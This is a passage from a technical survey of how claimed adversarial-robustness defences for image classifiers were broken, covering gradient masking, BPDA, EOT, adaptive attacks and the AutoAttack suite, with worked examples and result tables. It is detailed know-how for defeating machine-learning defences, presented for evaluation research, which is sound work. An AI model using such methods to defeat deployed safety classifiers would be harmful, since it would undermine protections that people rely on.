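Tramèr and Boneh checked this account by plotting the loss around individual test images, along the direction PGD had taken and the direction a gradient-free attack had taken. The loss looked like a staircase, flat and then suddenly high. They object to an earlier explanation, that the network's gradients were very small, because it would not explain why PGD works well on the same network in L∞. L2 PGD also rescales small gradients.

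*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) had already given the three filters as a reason to attack the published networks without gradients. It also reported a blind spot where those networks did worse than undefended ones.

This network still has informative gradients near the boundary between labels, where its output is changing. Brendel and colleagues designed an attack that uses them. It starts from a real test image with a different label, usually far from the original, and searches along the line between the two images for the point where the label changes. From there it repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to find a step of limited length that gets as close as possible to the original while keeping pixel values valid and staying on the boundary. It needs the gradient only to estimate the boundary's direction.

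On the published MNIST network, this attack reached a median L2 distance of 1.15, lower than the 1.4 from all of Schott and colleagues' attacks. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, a standard gradient method that starts near the original image, reached only 3.24, even after Brendel and colleagues had tuned its settings. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the two attacks reached 0.72 and 0.75, respectively. The threshold explanation would predict this similarity, since photographs are not mostly black and white and simple thresholds would destroy much of their content.

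The new attack also did better than PGD in L∞ at 0.33, just above the training budget, leaving 49.1% accuracy compared with 60.1%. A change of 0.33 is just enough to lift a black pixel over the first threshold, so masking may explain this gap too, although Brendel and colleagues did not test that.

### What a result in one norm is worth

Schott and colleagues describe the network as overfitted to the L∞ norm. They consider MNIST solved only when a network is at least 99% accurate and the changes that fool it produce digits that people also find ambiguous. The changes that fooled this network were visible but made little sense to people. They found that altering four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for an undefended network, so training for L∞ had made the network more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

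There is also evidence that a simple defence can get a good L∞ score on MNIST. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) put a fixed threshold layer in front of an ordinary network and, without changing the training method, came close to the best L∞ robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. This defence relies on MNIST's black-and-white pixels, so we can learn little from it about recognising objects in photographs.

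Thresholds explain only part of the result at 0.3. When Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Schott and colleagues built a network that rounds its inputs to black or white, and it kept 64% accuracy at 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network.

Tramèr and Boneh call the charge of overfitting "somewhat unfair", because the network does what its makers trained it to do. They also prove that, for some data, increasing robustness in one norm must reduce it in another. Their proof uses L∞ and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. Each input in their artificial task has one strong feature, which usually matches the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. A small L∞ change can shift all the weak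 features so that they correlate with the opposite label. An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature without changing the others.

If one attack reverses the weak features of inputs labelled +1 and the other reverses the strong feature of inputs labelled −1, the two kinds of input follow the same distribution, with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. Any prediction that is right for one kind is therefore wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing. The theorem concerns an artificial task that real images need not resemble, and it does not cover L∞ against L2. Tramèr and Boneh cite an earlier proof of a trade-off between those two norms, also for artificial data.

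The network's history supports making precise claims. "At least 89% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3" was specific enough for outsiders to test, and their attacks lowered the figure by about one percentage point. The L2 claim could also be tested, and it failed because Mądry and colleagues had supported it with only one kind of attack. Schott and colleagues are right that the L∞ claim, which held up, doesn't cover an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot, so anyone who expects such an attacker needs a test that includes one.

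### Reporting several norms

Suppose a tester attacks 100 images in both norms. The classifier fails on 20 under L∞ and 25 under L2, and 10 images are in both groups.

| | Survives L2 | Fails under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives L∞** | 65 | 15 |
| **Fails under L∞** | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% under L∞ and 75% under L2, with a mean of 77.5%. But an attacker who can choose the norm for each image succeeds on 35 of the 100 images, so the union accuracy, the share of images that survive every attack in every norm, is 65%. The mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks a norm at random before seeing the image. Tramèr and Boneh consider union accuracy the more natural measure for security.

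The two separate accuracies don't determine the union accuracy. With the same 80% and 75%, it would be 75% if every image that failed under L∞ also failed under L2, and 55% if no image failed under both. The tester therefore has to record the outcome for each image under both norms, and should publish the accuracy and budget for each norm next to the union accuracy. The label "union" is not enough to identify the measure, because *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, which would be 77.5% in this example.

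For the L∞-trained MNIST network, Tramèr and Boneh report accuracies of 91.1% under L∞, 12.1% under L1 and 11.3% under L2 attacks. The average is 38.2%, but only 6.8% of images are classified correctly under all three (the union accuracy). They then trained a network on whichever of the three attacks was worst for each image. Its union accuracy reached 52.4%, but its L∞ accuracy was only 71.7%. Gradient masking also reappeared even though training included L2 gradient attacks, with accuracy at 75.7% under L2 PGD and 56.0% under all L2 attacks.

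Even the union doesn't cover attackers who combine methods. Another of their MNIST networks, trained against both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of the two. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could split the budget between them.

The gap between a defence's average and worst-case results grows as testers add more kinds of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths each. A defence's score under each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained on that attack, so a defence with 30% accuracy scores 50 if that network has 60%. The highest average score was 67.76, while the highest worst-case score, based on each defence's weakest result across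 all 180 combinations of attack and strength, was 3.30.

A score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, since the specialised network can't exceed 100%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would get 10%. None of the defences had trained on all nine kinds of attack, so this is partly a test of how they handle unfamiliar attacks. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, a decline that the average alone would have hidden. They traced it to a single kind of attack, elastic distortion.

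Recent work on defending against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together shows modest gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a mixture of specialised networks, reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. The better of two earlier methods it compares against reached 15.86%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, the figures are 39.65% and 37.52%, with 73.58% accuracy on clean data. The attacker therefore still succeeds on almost half of the ImageNet-100 images that the network would otherwise get right.

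*S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first allows 8/255 in L∞, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and the second allows 2/255, 0.5 and 12. The L∞ test in the second set is redundant in principle, because an L2 budget of 0.5 already covers every L∞ change of up to 2.3/255.

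## Nine defences from 2018 tested again by informed attackers

The MNIST network's L2 result was a misleading measurement of one defence. For *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner investigated how common such measurements were. They examined the nine papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each defence under the norm and budget its own paper had chosen, so that a successful attack would contradict the original claim. Their attacker was open-box and adaptive, but could not see the values of any random numbers the defence drew.

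| Defence | Data and budget | Claimed accuracy | After the new attack | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Shattered gradients |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, relative L2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% | Shattered gradients, some also stochastic |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a detector | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | its makers' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% | Shattered gradients |
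| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | single-step test only | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% | Stochastic gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Stochastic gradients |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Vanishing gradients |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 length of about 4 | 96% | 55%, later 3% | Vanishing or exploding gradients |
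| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | about the same | 47% | Held up |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% | Held up |

Both defences that held up train on adversarial examples. The first is the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the second trains a network partly on examples made for an earlier network. The claim made for the second was accurate but modest. At the same budget of 0.015, the first method leaves over 70% accuracy.

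### Three ways to lose the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that leads towards adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design necessarily removes that gradient. They found three causes.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong gradients that arise when a defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or when its arithmetic breaks down numerically. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of 0s and 1s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the value usually alters none of the digits.

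Stochastic gradients come from random choices that the defence makes for each input. The attacker computes a gradient for one set of choices, and the defence then classifies the image using another.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies, such as many rounds of optimisation. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per round. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the attacker gets a gradient far too small or too large to be useful.

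Some of the original papers reported results that suggested their attacks were faulty. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its paper's white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, which should have been weaker. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, an attack with no limit on the L2 change succeeded less than 5% of the time, when it should always succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them fools a classifier that the gradient attack could not, the gradient attack is broken.

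### BPDA: differentiate a substitute

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which works out how the output depends on each input value. In BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth substitute on the backward pass only.

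Many defences clean an image with some function g before passing it to an ordinary network f. Since g is meant to return nearly the same image, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that it returns exactly the same image, which has a derivative of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\,\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the bare network's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one.

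Suppose an image has two values, and g rounds each to the nearest tenth. The score for the correct class is 3 times the first rounded value plus 4 times the second, and another class always scores 3.4. The image is (0.52, 0.48), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5). The correct class therefore scores 3.5, and the classifier labels the image correctly. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1 and takes steps of 0.02.

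Both 0.52 and 0.521 round to 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves the image. With BPDA, the attacker treats rounding as if it did nothing and gets the gradient (3, 4), so both values should fall.

| | Image | After rounding | Real score | Score if rounding is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3.48 |
| After step 1 | (0.50, 0.46) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3.34 |
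| After step 2 | (0.48, 0.44) | (0.5, 0.4) | 3.1 | 3.20 |

After two steps the real score is below 3.4 and the defended classifier gives the wrong label. The forward pass has to use the real defence, as the last column shows. An attacker who ignored rounding on both passes would see 3.34 after the first step and stop, but the defended system would still label that image correctly. In the real tests, using the substitute on both passes did not work at all against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

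The substitute can also be a function that changes the image. For thermometer encoding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each switch with a ramp that starts to rise when the colour value passes the switch's threshold. Accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. For the version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The defence's makers had trained that version against their own weak attack, which did not make it robust to a strong one.

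LID measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours are spread inside the network. Its makers argued that adversarial examples stand out on this measure. They had tried to evade it by adding the measure to the attack's loss, but the attack failed because the nearest neighbours change as the image moves, which makes the gradient for the current neighbours misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ignored the detector, so they needed no substitute for this gradient. Their attack aimed only to make the classifier mislabel images with high confidence. The classifier labelled 2% of the resulting images correctly, and the detector passed 97% as normal, compared with 98% of clean images. LID's makers had told them that it was not intended as a defence.

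### EOT: average over the randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image before classifying it, the attacker maximises the average loss over all such transformations. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n random draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

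Suppose one pixel's gradient is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. The attacker should increase the pixel's value, but an attacker who uses a single draw decreases it 40% of the time. An attacker who averages 100 draws gets the direction wrong about 2% of the time.

The random resizing defence scales a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its developers had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT does not need to try them all because it samples new combinations at every step. EOT cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the defence got it wrong in all ten trials.

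Some of the input transformations are both random and non-differentiable, such as image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked these transformations with BPDA within each random draw and EOT across the draws.

### Reparameterisation: search where the defence changes nothing

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image resembling its training data. To classify an image x, the defence runs gradient descent to find the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. G(z) should look like a normal digit, without the attacker's change. An attacker who differentiates through the whole search encounters vanishing or exploding gradients.

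Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the search. The attacker looks for a z such that G(z) is close to the original digit but misclassified. A perfect search would return G(z) unchanged, because the generator can already produce it, so the attacker has to differentiate through the generator only once. Against an idealised Defense-GAN with a perfect search, this attack always succeeded, but the changes were on average about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

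The real search is imperfect and shifts these images slightly, which is often enough to restore the right label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore used BPDA instead and succeeded on only 45% of images. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They looked for a z whose image stays misclassified after random noise is added, averaging over the noise as in EOT, so that the small shift no longer mattered. Accuracy fell to 3% under the same budget, or 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's makers had recommended. Most of the 55% accuracy under the BPDA attack was therefore due to the weakness of that attack.

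The budget is large, though. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives it as 0.0051, which on MNIST is the L2 length of the change divided by the 784 pixels, so the length is about 4. Mądry and colleagues thought that people would misread some digits at that distance, so a few of the 97% may be genuine changes of digit. The summary table in *Obfuscated Gradients* also lists an L2 budget of 0.005 for the ImageNet transformations, but that number appears to be a root-mean-square change per value, so the two budgets are not comparable.

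PixelDefend also moves an image towards more typical ones before classifying it, using a different kind of generative model. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

### An error in the attackers' copy

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) introduced SAP, which randomly switches off units inside a trained network, keeping the most active ones with the highest probability, and scales up those that remain. The 2018 attack averaged gradients over ten draws and reduced SAP's accuracy to 0%. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), by Guneet Dhillon, one of SAP's inventors, and Carlini, reports that the attack had targeted a faulty copy. SAP averages its output over many runs of the network, but the copy used a single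 run. To bring the clean accuracy back up to about 83%, Carlini had doubled the number of units sampled in each layer, which weakened the defence.

The original attack produced the chosen wrong label for less than half of the images when run against a correct copy of the defence, even after more than 10,000 steps at a budget of 0.031. Examples made on the same network without pruning succeeded against the defended network 70% of the time. A transfer attack had again beaten an open-box one, so Dhillon and Carlini suspected gradient masking and tried BPDA. They pruned on the forward pass but not the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

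The 2018 verdict on SAP was right, although the evidence for it was wrong. Carlini takes sole responsibility for the error and thinks the need for a different setting should have alerted him. He and Dhillon could trace it only because both teams had published their code. In slides for a 2018 conference talk, Carlini (2018) had reported that the team reproduced each paper's original result with its original attack and showed their findings to the defence's makers, but he conceded that they might still have made mistakes. Reproducing SAP's accuracy wasn't enough, because a copy can reach the same accuracy as the original defence while using a different method.

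Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA follows an incorrect gradient by design and often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

### White-box tests that ignored the defence

Later in 2018, Athalye and Carlini tested two ImageNet defences from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) is a trained network that cleans the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. HGD's developers had run what they called white-box attacks, but only on the classifier behind the denoiser. They concede in their paper that these "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition".

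Athalye and Carlini used an L∞ budget of 4/255, which is smaller than either paper had considered.

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy | Chosen wrong label reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Deflection | PGD with BPDA | 0% | 97% |
| HGD | Standard PGD through denoiser and classifier | 0% | 100% |

For Pixel Deflection, which is random, they counted the chosen label as reached only if the classifier gave it nine times out of ten.

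HGD has no random steps, and every step is differentiable, so there was no obfuscated gradient to repair. Standard PGD defeated it once attackers included the denoiser in the gradient calculation. It had seemed robust only because the earlier attacker did not know about the denoiser.

Carlini and Wagner introduced the oblivious attacker solely to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Athalye and Carlini point out that many earlier defences had already withstood this attacker.

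### Thirteen defences that had mostly been tested adaptively

By 2020 the makers of nearly every new defence ran adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from recent major conferences, picked to represent different ideas, and substantially reduced the claimed robustness of every one. They needed no new techniques to do it. Six of the thirteen show how the original tests had gone wrong:

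| Defence | L∞ budget, CIFAR-10 | Original test | Re-test | What the original test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | A usable gradient estimate |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Enough steps, large enough steps |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Stable arithmetic |
| Mixup Inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging at every step |
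| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% | Averaging over random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | A loss that matches the attacker's goal |

Tramèr and colleagues broke Ensemble Diversity, which Dong and colleagues tested under the name ADP, mostly by running attacks for longer and repeating them. The original evaluation used PGD with 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three restarts cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to the boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues, which reduced accuracy to 5% and, after a few repeats, to 0%. The original paper had used several attacks, but most of them were closely related to PGD and likely to fail together.

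Other developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adjusting it. ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its developers used BPDA for the reconstruction, as the 2018 work would suggest, but did not average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 deletions per step, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone achieves 40% or more.

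Mixup Inference blends the input with other random images and averages the classifier's outputs. The original adaptive attack ran several weak attacks and averaged the finished images, when it should have averaged the gradients at every step. Averaging the gradients lowered accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% of the network without Mixup Inference. An attack designed around a defence should do much better than one that ignores it, so the original results were already a sign that the attack might be weak. It had left accuracy at about 57%, compared with 63.4% for the oblivious attack.

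k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations, so the loss jumps whenever a different set of units wins. Its makers relied on transfer attacks to show that the defence did more than block gradients. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. They caution that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

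The adaptive attack on asymmetrical adversarial training had a less obvious fault. That defence has one detector per class and picks the class with the highest detector score. The attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising all the scores equally also does this but leaves the label unchanged, so even a perfect optimiser might not cause a misclassification. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others.

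The original test of one detector failed because its custom version of L∞ PGD left out the sign function, so the image barely moved whenever the classifier was confident and its gradient was tiny. With a budget of 0.1, this attack succeeded 8.5% of the time using the cross-entropy loss, compared with 32% using a loss whose gradient varies less. This gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues list unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets as reasons why many robustness tests remain unreliable.

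Tramèr and colleagues ask readers not to use their attacks as templates, because for any fixed attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. Language-model agents may change that, because an agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, though a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

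### What a failed attack can establish

Even if a defender does all of this properly, a better attack may exist, so accuracy under the attacks tried is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The same limit applies to the re-testers' own results, as the drop in Defense-GAN's accuracy from 55% to 3% showed.

A good-faith adaptive test can rule out the known ways of being wrong. Tramèr and colleagues trust the 37% accuracy they measured under attack for asymmetrical adversarial training partly because the defence is simple and contains nothing likely to mask gradients. Attacks on its detectors with no limit on perturbation size also produce recognisable pictures of the target class, as they do for other networks known to be robust. The attack is simple too, which leaves less room for mistakes, and doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.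 If the true accuracy is near zero, the test must have a flaw that none of these checks would reveal.

A tester can also measure directly whether an attack finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant them as follows:

1. Take a test image and the defended network, and keep every layer except the last.
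2. Create random variations of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes to separate the inner variations from the edge ones. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the clean image. Every edge variation is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a competent attack should find one.
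5. Try about the same number of random points as the attack used. If these succeed too, the test was too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all with L∞ budgets. For eleven of them, the attack used in the original evaluation failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's group broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test.

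An attack that passes the test may still miss adversarial examples on the original network, which has a different last layer. A failed test is more decisive, because an attack that misses planted examples gives no reason to believe that the original network has no adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reviewer can reject a proof by pointing to a wrong line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer could reject a robustness claim because the attack used to support it fails the test, without first breaking the defence.

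## One standard attack suite run on many published defences

An attack designed by hand for one defence takes an expert's time, and its result depends on the expert's choices. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that anyone can run on a classifier without tuning. Croce and Hein offered it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

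They started from the idea that PGD's results depend on the tester's choice of step size and the scale of the network's scores, neither of which is related to robustness.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven different step sizes on adversarially trained networks. In most runs the loss levelled off after a few steps, at a level that depended on the step size. The runs with very small steps kept improving for longer, but their final results were no better. An attack reported as "PGD with 1,000 steps" may therefore have stopped making progress early on.

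Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, asks the tester only for the number of steps. The first step has size 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and the attack halves the step size when progress stalls. It makes this decision at checkpoints that get closer together as the attack goes on. With 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

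1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best image it has found. At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps have size 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255. The attack therefore explores the allowed set with large steps before searching near the best point with smaller ones. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move, a standard technique called momentum.

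APGD did better than the best of six tuned versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks when both used the cross-entropy loss. The exceptions were mostly networks on which PGD worked best with a large fixed step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks mask their gradients, so that jumping around the allowed set almost at random works better than following the gradient.

### How confident scores erase the gradient

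The second problem is the cross-entropy loss. Write z for the logits, p for the confidence scores that softmax makes from them, and y for the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The first term lowers the true class's logit and the others raise the logits of the other classes. When the network assigns nearly all the probability to the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms shrink. In exact arithmetic this would not affect an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But networks usually run in single precision, a number format with about seven significant digits and a smallest positive value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything much smaller is rounded to zero.

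Suppose a network has only two classes and gives a photograph the logits 5 for "frog" and 3 for "ship". Multiplying both by 10 or 100 cannot change any label, but it changes the gradient:

| Logits (frog, ship) | Confidence in "ship" | Weight on the frog logit, p_y − 1 | Weight on the ship logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50, 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 after rounding | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
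| 500, 300 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding |

In the second row, the attack can still raise the score for "ship", but its steps are no longer chosen to lower the score for "frog". In the third row, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD stops moving. A defender could get this result by multiplying the last layer by 100, without making the classifier more robust.

Croce and Hein tested a published network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. It was 81.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced that only to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. The accuracy originally reported under attack was 43.17%, so that evaluation must have used an attack that avoided the problem.

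### The difference-of-logits ratio

Instead of relying on testers to rescale the logits, Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores their scale, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{r-z_y}{h-t}$$

Here r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and h and t are the highest and third-highest logits overall. With logits of 5 for "frog", 3 for "ship" and 1 for "lorry", the loss for a frog is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Adding 10 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is right and positive when it is wrong.

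An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator. It also avoids softmax, but it grows with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle still cause problems. Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested, attacks using this older loss left a network with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and at most 5 points less.

The suite uses a targeted version, which runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The chosen class's logit replaces r in the numerator. The denominator becomes the top logit minus the average of the third and fourth, because otherwise the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the chosen class ranked third.

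The choice of loss made more difference than the step-size rule. Average accuracy over the 43 L∞-trained networks was 54.84% under the best fixed setting of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss.

### FAB and Square

Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of APGD, one with each loss. The other two work differently, so they are less likely to fail on the same images as APGD.

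FAB is an open-box attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within a budget. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and a chosen wrong class as flat, then moves towards that boundary. It often works on networks that mask the gradient of the loss. Square is a query attack that uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if the network's scores get worse.

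Each run of an open-box attack takes 100 steps, and Square makes at most 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

The extra attacks matter most when gradients are misleading. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the two versions of APGD left 40.0% and 32.3% accuracy. Square left 20.4%, and the whole suite left 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% originally reported. Square beat the open-box attacks, which points to gradient masking. Running Square for longer cut accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues cut it to 0.16% with a hand-built attack, so 18.5% was still a large overestimate.

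### What changed when the suite was run

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from papers at recent leading conferences. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an earlier evaluation that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

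The table gives seven of their 25 networks for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The second network is by Rice, Wong and Kolter, who stopped adversarial training early to keep the network from overfitting.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
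| Local linearisation | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| A replacement for the softmax cross-entropy in training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |

Sixteen of the 25 networks changed in accuracy by less than 6 points, and the other nine fell by between 11 and 40. The two networks with the highest reported accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, turned out to be less robust than the original method of Mądry and colleagues. The largest drop in the study was on MNIST, where one network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

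The results of the separate attacks show how the robustness of adversarial interpolation training was overestimated. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 71.40%, slightly above the reported figure. Switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 49.40%. Targeted DLR, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn, lowered it to 37.54%, and the whole suite lowered it to 36.45%. The gap is larger for the last network in the table, which had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under targeted DLR.

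The L2 results changed much less. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, none of the five networks lost more than 4 points, and the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

In one case the suite's accuracy can be compared with a proof. A network trained for provable robustness on MNIST kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and its developers had verified that at least 93.32% of images were safe. The true figure is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, a much narrower range than an attack alone can establish.

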